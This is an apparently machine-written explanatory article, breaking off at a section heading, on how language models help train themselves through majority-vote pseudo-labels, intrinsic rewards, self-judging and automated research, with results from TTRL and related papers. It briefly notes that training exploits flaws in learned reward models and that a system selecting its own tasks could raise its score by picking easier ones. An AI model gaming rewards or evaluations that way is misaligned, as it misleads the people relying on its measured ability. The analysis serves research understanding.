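# AI self-improvement in training: without labels, without data, and with automated research

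## The training loop and what people supply to it

Self-improvement in AI training means that an AI model does part of the work of training itself or its successor. It may grade its own answers, write its own practice problems, or choose the experiments and settings that shape the next model. The idea is decades older than any system able to try it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) recounts how I. J. Good argued for an "intelligence explosion" and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a machine that rewrites itself once it can prove the change helps. Working versions are recent. Of the 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 in the survey, 74% appeared in 2026, though part of the search method favoured new work.

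A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set these weights by pretraining, which trains the network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of mostly human writing. The resulting base model can continue a text plausibly but has not been trained for any particular task. Most work on self-improvement concerns the training that follows pretraining.

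### One problem, eight attempts

For example, a model might be given the problem "What is 17 × 24?", whose answer is 408. The model attempts it several times, say eight. Each attempt is called a rollout, and the rollouts differ because the model's word choices are partly random. Suppose three rollouts end in 408 and five end in other numbers. A short program compares each final number with 408 and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the three correct rollouts slightly more likely and the five wrong ones slightly less likely. The process repeats with the next problem, many thousands of times in all.

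The algorithm determines how much more probable the correct rollouts become. The usual choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the de facto standard. GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the average for the same problem. Here three of the eight rollouts are correct, so the average is 0.375, and each correct rollout scores +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375 (the original version also divides by the spread of the rewards). If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model therefore needs problems that it solves some of the time, and these become difficult to supply once the model has to write them itself.

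The general method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a second model on people's preferences and lets it score the answers. RLVR puts a checking function in its place. *DéjàQ* (2026) writes the quantity to maximise as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) \right]$$

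Here x is the problem, y is a rollout, π_θ is the model with its current weights θ, and r is the reward, which is 0 or 1. The other term measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

The formula doesn't specify where x comes from or what r compares y with. In *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), training draws pairs (x, a) of a problem and its correct answer, and the reward compares y with a. The answer a is the label, and it comes from outside the model. Much of the work on self-improvement removes a, then x, and then lets an AI system choose the rest of the formula.

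Developers prefer a program to a learned scorer when one is available. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that a program returns the same score every time and takes almost no compute to run, while a learned reward model is an approximation whose flaws training tends to exploit. But a program works only if the task has a checkable result. For open-ended writing, developers often fall back on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another language model scores one at a time. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics extend training beyond maths and code but make it depend heavily on the quality of that judge. Even a program can miss errors. The one for 17 × 24 reads only the last number, so a rollout with two errors that cancel out earns the full reward.

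### Six things people supply

In the ordinary version of this loop, people supply six things.

1. The starting model. Usually this is a base model, and with it comes everything that pretraining extracted from human text.
2. The problems. Somebody wrote "17 × 24", or wrote the program that generates such questions.
3. The check on answers. In arithmetic this is the label 408 and the comparison; in programming it is usually a set of tests. Anything that does this job is a verifier.
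4. The training recipe: the mix of data, the algorithm, the settings and the code. Eight rollouts instead of sixty-four is part of the recipe, and so is the value of β.
5. The goal and its evaluation. Somebody decided that arithmetic was worth improving and chose the test that would show whether it had improved.
6. The decision to stop or release. Somebody looks at the results, ends the run, and decides whether anyone else gets to use the model.

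The check and the evaluation are easy to confuse because both may be a list of correct answers. The check scores every rollout, and those scores are used to update the weights, while the evaluation only measures the model from outside the loop. If a model supplies its own check and the check is wrong, its reward can rise while its real ability falls, and only a separate evaluation will reveal the decline. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) builds this separation into its mathematics. Whatever selects the training tasks must not control the evaluation tasks, or the system could raise its score by picking easier ones.

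Jiang divides the loop more coarsely, into a component that selects goals, one that gives feedback and one that makes the update. A system counts as self-evolving if it performs at least one of these itself. This requirement is low, which is sensible because hardly any system performs all three. But the definition covers only what happens after set-up, so it doesn't count the starting model as something people provide, which is a large omission for language models.

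### Three stages of handing over

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) sorts training methods by the data they need. The least automated methods need both problems and answers. Intermediate methods typically have only the problems, and the model generates its own supervision. The most automated methods start with no dataset, and the model writes the problems too.

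The upper two levels correspond to the first two stages of self-improvement in training. Zero-label training keeps the question "17 × 24" but removes the answer "408". The model might sample many answers and treat the most common one as correct (majority voting), using it as a pseudo-label. Zero-data training removes the question too, so the model has to come up with "17 × 24", or something harder, before it can practise.

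"Zero data" methods normally still start from a base model trained on human text. The levels describe only the dataset, and Yang and colleagues treat dependence on other models as a separate dimension. Their definition of self-improvement allows outside verifiers and even stronger teacher models, as long as the loop runs without people once it has started. Two zero-data methods can therefore check answers in completely different ways. Absolute Zero runs code to get its answers, while other methods rely on the model's own votes. A reward is external if it depends on something outside the model, such as a program run, and intrinsic if it is computed only from the model's outputs or confidence.

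In automated research, the third stage, AI systems choose the hypotheses, the experiments or the training recipe. This stage lies outside the data scale. For 17 × 24, the system might decide how many rollouts to take, whether to replace GRPO, or whether to use computing time on multiplication at all. Chen and colleagues put 139 of their 1,250 papers in a separate category for this work, compared with 340 on models that train on their own data or rewards.

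The stages are ordered by what people hand over to the AI system: first the answers, then the problems, then the training recipe and sometimes part of the goal. This order is not chronological. FunSearch, in which a language model rewrites programs and an automatic evaluator scores them, found new mathematical constructions before most of the zero-label work existed. A system at a later stage may also still rely on people for what was handed over at an earlier one. For example, an agent that tunes a training recipe often uses human-written data and a human-made benchmark, so people still supply the problems, labels and evaluation. In that respect, it is less independent than a small model that practises on its own puzzles.

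The sixth item, the decision to stop or release, has been automated least. Chen and colleagues classify each method by who validates the improvement. In the first arrangement, a person reviews each change. In the second, an automatic signal drives the loop while people audit the outcome and control deployment. In the third, nobody reviews anything. Nearly all the papers in their survey use the second.

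### Weights, prompts and "test time"

A model's behaviour depends on its weights and on the text it receives, such as instructions, examples and notes from earlier tasks. In *Learning to Self-Evolve*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish methods that change the weights from methods that rewrite only the text. Only the first kind is training. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of versions tested on coding benchmarks. It improves the software around a language model whose weights stay fixed.

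Normally a model's weights are frozen after training, before it sees any test problems. In test-time training, the model keeps updating its weights after deployment or on the test questions themselves, by sampling rollouts for a problem and computing a reward. *Learning to Self-Evolve* classifies such methods as test-time evolution. The survey of 1,250 papers puts them under deployment but describes them as straddling the boundary with training. "Test-time" refers to when the update happens, but the mechanism is the loop described above, so these methods count as training. Their results are harder to interpret because a higher score on the problems the model trained on may not carry over to others.

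### STaR and AlphaZero

Two earlier systems each removed part of what people supply. One, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), was designed to teach a model step-by-step reasoning without thousands of human-written explanations. The researchers gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the 9,741 training questions of CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life), the correct choices, and ten worked examples. For each question, the model wrote out its reasoning and an answer. A filter kept the reasoning that led to the correct choice, the researchers fine-tuned the original model on it, and the improved model wrote the next batch.

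This loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions, because its failed attempts are left out of the training data. The researchers therefore showed the model the correct answer, had it write reasoning that led there, and trained it on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. The model wrote the explanations, but people still supplied the correct answers, which served as both filter and hint. On CommonsenseQA, the final model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size. The improvement is clearer in addition. Given only worked examples, GPT-J added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. After 16 rounds of training, it reached 89.5% on addition of one- to five-digit numbers, compared with 76.3% for the same kind of training without written reasoning.

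Yang and colleagues classify STaR somewhat inconsistently. Their table places it at the lowest level of automation, but their pseudo-code uses it as the example of a method that needs only problems. The table is right, because STaR also needs answers. The model doesn't use them when it first writes its reasoning, but the filter uses them immediately afterwards.

AlphaZero learned with much less human input, but in a much narrower domain. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues began with random weights and no human games. The program played both sides, choosing moves with a search guided by its own network. The rules determined the result of each game, scored as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. The network then learned to predict that result from each position and to choose the moves the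 search had favoured without searching. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the games, and it later played a 100-game match against Stockfish without losing a game.

Of the six items on the list, people supplied almost no starting model, no problems beyond the opening position, and no labels. They did supply the rules, which generate unlimited practice games and determine the result of each one without error. That combination is rare outside games. Even within games, the researchers had to train a separate network for each one, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. Language has no rules that determine whether an essay is good or an arbitrary calculation is correct, so a language model trained without labels needs another way to check its answers.

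### Why checking can be easier than producing

Training a model on its own judgements can help only if those judgements are better than its answers. For many problems there is reason to expect this, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a fair amount of trial and error, but checking 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. Writing a program is hard, while running it on a few inputs is quick and easy. A proof may take months to find, yet a proof assistant, software that accepts only valid logical steps, can check it line by line.

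The advantage varies from problem to problem, and it is small for 17 × 24. Without the label, the obvious way to check 408 is to do the multiplication again. A quicker check is that the answer must end in 8, because 7 × 4 is 28, but 308 passes that check too. A model trained with it would earn full reward for missing the carry and answering 308, and more training would make the error more frequent.

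In the theoretical work that Yang and colleagues review, a model can learn from its own signal only if it is better at telling good answers from bad than at producing good ones. Researchers call this difference in ability the generation–verification gap. Training then consists mostly of sharpening, which moves probability towards good answers that the model could already produce but rarely did. One proof that Yang and colleagues cite shows that the verifier's accuracy limits how far the model can improve.

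It is doubtful that a model has such a gap when it only rereads its own work. Chen, Wang and Qu cite an influential study by Huang and colleagues, which found that without outside feedback, language models largely failed to correct their own reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Chen, Wang and Qu rank the available checks from most to least reliable: proof checkers, program runs and tests, learned judges, and the model's own confidence and consistency. The last category includes agreement among a model's own answers, the signal behind majority voting. They find that stronger checks go with stronger self-improvement, though they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law.

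## Majority voting in place of answer labels

Agreement among a model's own answers is one of the weakest checks available, but it is easy to compute and applies to any problem with a short final answer. Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (*TTRL*; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this agreement as its entire reward. The method removes labels from the training loop and changes little else. People still choose the problems, the starting model, the training recipe and the evaluation.

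### How TTRL works

For each problem, the model samples 64 rollouts. A short program extracts the final answer from each one and counts how often each answer occurs. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, even if it has far less than half the votes. Each rollout gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. The GRPO update uses only 32 of the 64 rollouts to save computing time. When the problem comes up again, the updated model generates new rollouts for a new vote, so the pseudo-label can change.

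In the earlier 17 × 24 example, suppose three of eight rollouts end in the correct answer, 408. If the five wrong answers are 308, 308, 398, 418 and 508, then 408 wins the vote and every rollout gets the same reward as it would with the real label. If four of the five wrong rollouts miss the carry and end in 308, then 308 wins by four votes to three, and training makes that error more likely.

Zuo and colleagues trained on the test questions without the answers, separately for each benchmark. They went through the questions 10 to 80 times and then measured accuracy on the same questions, so the scores aren't comparable with those of a model that wasn't trained on them.

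### Results across models

The benchmarks were AIME 2024 (30 hard competition problems with whole-number answers), AMC (easier competition problems), MATH-500 (500 problems of mixed difficulty) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four options each). The table shows the percentage of single attempts that were correct before and after training. Alibaba makes the Qwen models and Meta makes the Llama models. Mistral is a French AI company, and DeepSeek is a Chinese one.

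| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | – |
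| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 1.3 → 3.3 | 19.7 → 28.9 | 52.4 → 57.8 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 | – |

In the headline result, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from solving about 4 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 to about 12. The same model's score on GPQA-Diamond fell slightly from 29.1%. Guessing among four options gets 25%, so the model started with little knowledge that voting could use. The two Mistral models gained 5 to 10 points on the easier sets but stayed near zero on AIME, where they almost never reach the right answer and the majority vote therefore rarely selects it.

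Zuo and colleagues tested this dependence on prior ability by splitting MATH-500 into its five difficulty levels and training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level separately. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest level and from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. They concluded that the model knew too little to learn from the harder questions. But the untrained model did almost as badly on the easiest problems as on the hardest, which would be surprising if the mathematics was what held it back. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (word fragments) against a limit of 3,072, and training cut the average to 624. The untrained model probably often rambled or reached the limit, and part of the gain probably came from learning to state an answer and stop.

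### How training can beat the model's own vote

A simpler way to use votes is to skip the training, sample many answers from the original model and submit the most common one. The models trained with TTRL scored higher than this vote, even though voting supplies all of TTRL's supervision. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, the average single attempt after training scored more than 20 points higher than the original model's vote over 16 attempts. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, single attempts after training beat the original model's vote over 64 attempts on every benchmark compared. On MATH-500, that model also improved almost as fast as a copy trained on the correct answers.

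Part of the explanation is that the vote improves along with the model. Older self-training methods collected one batch of majority answers and fine-tuned on them, while TTRL recounts the votes at every step. An update on one problem also changes the weights the model uses for all the others. If the vote is right on some problems, what the model learns from them can make the right answer win on a similar problem where it was narrowly losing.

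Zuo and colleagues add a less obvious reason, which they call a "lucky hit". Suppose the eight answers to 17 × 24 are 308, 308, 408, 388, 398, 418, 428 and 508. The pseudo-label is 308, which is wrong, but the last five answers are also wrong and correctly get a reward of 0. Five of the eight rewards are therefore correct. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the initial vote picked the right answer for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct because the model's wrong answers were scattered. The most frequent answer accounted for 16.6% of all the model's answers.

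The 92% is less reassuring than it looks because, whenever the pseudo-label is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer and all the correct rewards are zeros. Lucky hits also depend on the wrong answers staying scattered, but training on votes concentrates them.

### The sharpening theorem

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a team that overlaps with the one behind TTRL, worked out where this concentration leads. Let p be the probability that a rollout on some problem ends in the majority answer. Suppose that training continued on the current votes until the reward and the penalty for drifting balanced each other. He and colleagues call the result the optimal policy; one can think of it as a full update. It changes p to

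$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

where β is again the size of the penalty. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of p to 1 − p: a full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β).

With β = 1 the factor is e, about 2.7. A majority answer that starts at 40% rises to 64% after one full update, 83% after two and 93% after three. If that answer is right, these percentages are also the model's accuracy on the problem. If it is wrong, it grows just as fast, because the formula doesn't depend on correctness. In that case, if the right answer starts at 30% and other wrong answers share the remaining 30%, the right answer falls to 18%, then 8%, then 3.5%.

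The formula assumes a full update, but each step of real training is small, so p moves much less. He et al. followed four MATH-500 problems with 1,024 rollouts per step. On one problem, the majority answer's share rose from 12.7% to 15.5% in the first step, which multiplies its odds by about 1.26. The share was 39% after ten steps, 91% after twenty and 99.8% after fifty. On the other three problems, it ended above 98%.

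Their theorem shows that p converges to 1 if the same answer keeps winning the vote and every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to a full update. The convergence is geometric, meaning that the gap to 100% eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor per update. With full updates and β = 1, the gap falls to about 37% of its previous size each time; with partial updates it shrinks more slowly. In the limit, every line of reasoning that leads to another answer has probability zero, and those that lead to the majority answer keep their original proportions, so the model has gained no new reasoning on that problem.

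The derivation also assumes that the drift penalty is measured from the current model at every update. If it were measured from a fixed copy of the initial model, the majority answer in the example would rise to 64% and stop there, because the penalty would cancel any further gain. Some real recipes do use a fixed copy, so the theorem does not describe them exactly. TTRL does not get this protection, because the objective that Zuo and colleagues write down has no drift penalty and nothing else in it limits p.

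The assumption of a stable winner is more doubtful. It held on all four of He and colleagues' test problems, but each of those runs trained on a single problem and used far more rollouts than ordinary training. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked every problem in ordinary TTRL runs and found that the winning answer often changes early on. On the MATH-500 problems that a small Llama model ended up getting wrong or getting worse at, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time at the start of training and almost never by the last third. The theorem treats each problem in isolation, so it doesn't cover cases where updates on other problems cause the correct answer to lose its lead.

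Lin and colleagues pooled three models and two benchmarks and sorted the problems by how performance on them changed after training. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably, and training only made them more consistent there. Another 21.6% got worse, and 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. The last two figures aren't directly comparable, because it takes less for accuracy to drop on a solvable problem than for a model to learn to solve a new one. The share that got worse also varied widely by model. On MATH-500, it was 53.8% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. The losses don't show in the Llama model's average score, which rose from 43.9% to 52.1% because gains on problems it could already partly solve outweighed them.

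### Rise, then fall

The theorem predicts problems if training continues long enough with too many wrong majority answers. To test this in practice, He and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems, one using majority votes and the other using the correct answers. They tested both copies on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 during training. At first the copy trained on votes scored as well as the other or slightly better. Later its voting reward kept rising because its answers agreed with each other more often, but a smaller share of its rewards were correct and its test scores fell.

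He and colleagues then varied the sampling temperature (how random the word choices are), the batch size, the drift penalty and the number of rollouts. These settings affected when the model collapsed, but it collapsed under nearly all of them. When they combined the most stable choices, the model lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data, before collapsing.

Majority voting was one of five intrinsic rewards that He and colleagues tested on the same model and data, tuning each separately. The other four are based on the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigns to each next token.

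| Intrinsic reward | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | An answer that matches the most frequent one | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from an even spread | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high product of the probabilities of all tokens in the response | Responses became too short |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |
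| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetitive text |

The failures in the lower rows follow from the formulas. If every token has probability 0.9, a response of 10 tokens has probability 0.35 and one of 20 tokens only 0.12, so the product favours shorter responses. Averaging removes the penalty on length but rewards repetition. Once a model has written the same phrase a few times, the next repetition is almost certain, so each one raises the average. Voting held up better because it depends only on the final answer, which avoids both problems.

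Other experiments produced the same ranking. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 30 combinations of model and benchmark. RENT, an entropy-based method, collapsed in 11 of them, and TTRL collapsed in 3.

He and colleagues go further and call the eventual collapse inevitable, but their runs don't establish that. Most of the runs used one small base model. When they repeated the training with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Qwen model already fine-tuned on reasoning, the share of correct rewards stayed above 80% throughout. For the comparable base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was near zero by step 200. The fine-tuned model might have collapsed in a longer run, but it is equally possible that its majority answers were right often enough for the sharpening to be mostly harmless.

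### Single problems and small datasets

To study sharpening on individual problems, He and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 random MATH-500 problems for 100 rounds, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. They checked the model's default answer, which is the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next token. On 22 problems, that answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. The answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the two that improved, the rollout with the highest reward had usually been correct even while the default answer was wrong.

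He and colleagues also used those two problems to test whether training on other problems would help. They chose six problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong, and trained the model on each one separately. The model grew more confident in its errors on those problems, yet its answers to the two test problems changed from wrong to right. Sharpening the model on one problem apparently makes it favor its likeliest answers on others too, which helps wherever the right answer is already close to being the most likely. The two test problems were known to be of that kind, so the experiment shows that such transfer can happen, but not how common it is.

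This generality also makes a large dataset dangerous. He and colleagues trained on random subsets of DAPO-17k, from 32 problems up to 16,384, for 600 steps each. With 128 problems or fewer, the model stayed stable. With 512 or more, the reward and the true accuracy diverged. The results at 32 and 512 problems were consistent across all three random seeds. The model trained on 512 problems ended up about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32. They suggest that the model can satisfy the reward on a few dozen problems by memorising answers, with small local changes to its weights, while thousands of problems require a change in its general behaviour that includes the errors.

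The harshest version of the test used 32 problems on which the untrained model confidently voted for a wrong answer. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was correct, but scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose.

TTRL's benchmarks are mostly small, with 30 problems in AIME and 83 in the usual AMC set, so its good results fit this explanation. In a direct comparison by He and colleagues, voting on 40 AMC problems led to a stable improvement, while voting on DAPO-17k led to the usual rise and fall. They therefore call test-time training a safe application, though "safer" would be more accurate, since two of the three TTRL collapses that Wang and colleagues recorded were on AIME 2025, another set of 30 problems, with models that could solve almost none of them. TTRL can also do damage without a recorded collapse. It lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score from 39.5% to 10.9% on the maths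 part of MMLU-Pro, which has 1,351 multiple-choice questions.

### Model Collapse Step

Models differ greatly in how long they can train on majority votes before collapsing. He and colleagues measure this with the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct. By then, the rollouts on almost every problem agree on a wrong answer, so no scattered errors are left to receive correct rewards by luck. A model that lasts longer presumably started with more correct majorities.

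The timing of the collapse is useful for choosing a base model. Developers normally find out which model will benefit most from reinforcement learning by training every candidate with correct answers and comparing the results. He and colleagues did this for seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families (OLMo is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI). They then trained the same models on majority votes, with settings chosen to speed up the collapse. Three models collapsed after 14, 19 and 22 steps, and the other four after 112 to 195 steps. Models that collapsed later also gained more from training with correct answers. The collapse runs used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full runs with correct answers. They also predicted the gains better than pass@k, which measures how often at least one of k attempts is correct.

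He and colleagues list the absence of labels as another advantage, but this doesn't quite follow from their definition. The training needs no labels, but the share of correct rewards is measured against the true answers, so detecting a drop below 1% requires those answers. A label-free version would need a substitute signal for the collapse. Seven models are also a small sample for a correlation.

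### Random rewards and memorised benchmarks

Most of the impressive results for voting come from Qwen models on well-known maths benchmarks, and in 2025 two groups found reasons to distrust results from that combination. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, including some that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Rewarding correct answers raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, and majority voting raised it by 27.1. But rewarding incorrect answers raised it by 24.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. On this model and benchmark, the information in the votes added perhaps six points to the gain from random rewards.

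Their explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math already uses some helpful methods, such as working through a problem in computer code, and that almost any reinforcement learning makes it use them more often. The same spurious rewards mostly did not help Llama and OLMo models.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the suspicion that Qwen had seen the test problems during training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for more than half of them. It did so for none of the problems on a benchmark published after the model. If a model has memorised a question, it may have memorised the answer too, and sharpening could then make it give that answer more often without improving its reasoning. Wu and colleagues also generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards produced steady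 gains, but random or inverted rewards didn't.

TTRL's results with other model families partly support it. Voting raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 by 15.1 points, and spurious rewards rarely helped Llama models, so the votes must have carried some information. TTRL also improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME 2025, from 6.4% to 15.6% in the runs of Lin and colleagues and from 6.1% to 17.4% in those of Wang and colleagues. Memorised answers can't explain these gains, because the questions appeared months after the Qwen2.5 models, but each gain amounts to about three questions out of thirty.

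The objection about habits is harder to answer. According to He and colleagues, *No Free Lunch* (Yanzhi Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributed the early gains from intrinsic rewards largely to models learning the expected output format. That fits both the shorter answers in the TTRL runs and the experiment with 32 wrong majorities, where what was in effect a spurious reward worked. Voting does seem to give a real training signal, but the jump from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 is poor evidence of how strong that signal is, because the model used improves under almost any reward.

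### Repairs to voting

By 2026 several groups were trying to make voting more robust, and Wang and colleagues drew a useful distinction between two kinds of voting error. In the first, the model's most probable answer is correct, but another answer happens to win in the sampled rollouts. In the second, the model's most probable answer is wrong, so the vote would select it even with unlimited rollouts.

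More rollouts cure only the bad luck. Wang and colleagues prove this for the simplified case of two possible answers. If each rollout is right with probability ρ, then the chance that a vote among m rollouts misses the model's true favourite is at most

$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

With ρ = 0.6, this bound is about 27% for 65 rollouts and 0.6% for 257. With ρ = 0.4, the bounds are the same, but the favourite is now the wrong answer, so a vote among 257 rollouts will be wrong at least 99.4% of the time. It will also look as decisive as a correct vote.

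When a vote is narrow, the cautious response is to abstain. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary GRPO does nearly the opposite. Because it divides by the spread of the rewards, it reinforces each agreeing rollout more strongly when fewer agree, with an advantage of 1.73 if a quarter agree and 0.58 if three quarters do. The paper's method, SCRL, accepts a pseudo-label only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. In the earlier example, the wrong answer's lead of 40% to 30% would be too small, so the model would receive no positive label for that problem. SCRL also penalises answers that are both rare and written with above-average uncertainty, on the theory that it is easier to spot a bad answer than to identify the right one.

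Across five benchmarks, SCRL beat TTRL by an average of 0.7 to 1.6 points with Qwen2.5-3B and by nearly 8 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the larger gain comes from one science and maths benchmark, Minerva, where TTRL failed, scoring around 11%, while SCRL reached 43%. On the other four, SCRL led by an average of about 2 points in that run. SCRL seems more useful for protecting against failed runs than for improving successful ones.

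Lin and colleagues' method, TTRL-Guard, tracks how the vote changes over time. It reduces the reward on a problem while the winning answer keeps switching, and gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes. It also skips many updates on problems where a once-contested answer has become dominant, because that is how a right answer disappears. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 24.1% under TTRL to 29.2% for the small Llama model, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. The share of problems on which the Llama model got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%.

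Wang and colleagues' fix turns the votes into pairs of preferred and rejected responses. On problems with a narrow vote, it makes smaller updates by concentrating on pairs that the model already ranks in the preferred order. It also stores the responses to any problem on which all rollouts once agreed, and trains the model back towards them if the vote later changes. The method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, though two of the 24 are ties on AIME 2025 in which every method collapsed. The comparison is otherwise fair because it uses accuracy at the end of training. Picking each method's best point during training would require labels and would hide any later decline in accuracy.

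All three repairs depend on signs of doubt: a narrow vote, a change in the winning answer, or uncertain wording. A model that is confidently and consistently wrong shows none of these. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this error is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision, and their method does not correct it. Storing unanimous answers could even preserve it.

Voting has a different weakness on problems with several valid answers. In *MS-TTRL*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks such as reconstructing a three-dimensional structure from incomplete evidence, where many structures fit, and measured what share of the valid answers each model found. After training with TTRL, Qwen3-8B found 9% of the valid structures. In several such settings, nearly all of the trained models' answers were valid, but the models kept repeating the same one. Zhang and colleagues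 replaced the vote by having the model check each distinct answer itself, and they gave extra reward to rare answers that passed. Qwen3-8B then found 57%. Across four tasks and three models, the new method beat the best label-free alternative by an average of 19 points. On MACE-Math, the only benchmark of ordinary mathematics, it also beat voting, by 44% to 34%, but the model found fewer valid answers than before training.

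## Models that grade their own written answers

Voting works only if a program can tell when two answers are the same. It can match numbers, but correct proofs of the same theorem differ in wording, as do essays and conversational replies. For such tasks, developers replace the vote with a judge, which is the model itself or a copy of it. The judge reads an answer alongside grading instructions and writes an assessment that ends in a score. Developers use that score as the reward or to choose which answers to train on.

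### From written principles to self-rewarding

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, is an early example. Developers had been paying people to label answers as more or less harmful. Anthropic instead wrote a set of principles, had the model criticise and revise its own answers, and used the principles in place of human harmlessness labels.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model both write and grade answers to general requests, so that its grading could improve along with its writing. They first fine-tuned the base model Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A model had written the grading examples, but the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers as people had. This first round produced a model called M1.

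The last two of the three training rounds used the model's own judgements. In the second round, a separate, fixed model wrote new requests. M1 wrote four answers to each and scored them out of 5 for qualities such as relevance and clarity, averaging three scores per answer. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair. Training M1 on 3,964 of these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, produced M2. M2 then judged 6,942 pairs for the third round, which produced M3.

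The three models won 9.9%, 15.4% and 20.4% of comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Compared directly with M2, M3 won on 47.7% of requests and lost on 12.5%. GPT-4 judged both contests, so these figures reflect another language model's judgments. Training also relied on an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, which compared successive versions to determine when to stop.

The gains did not extend to mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. In a later extension, the model also judged its own judgements, but *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) still describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics.

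### Measuring the generation–verification gap
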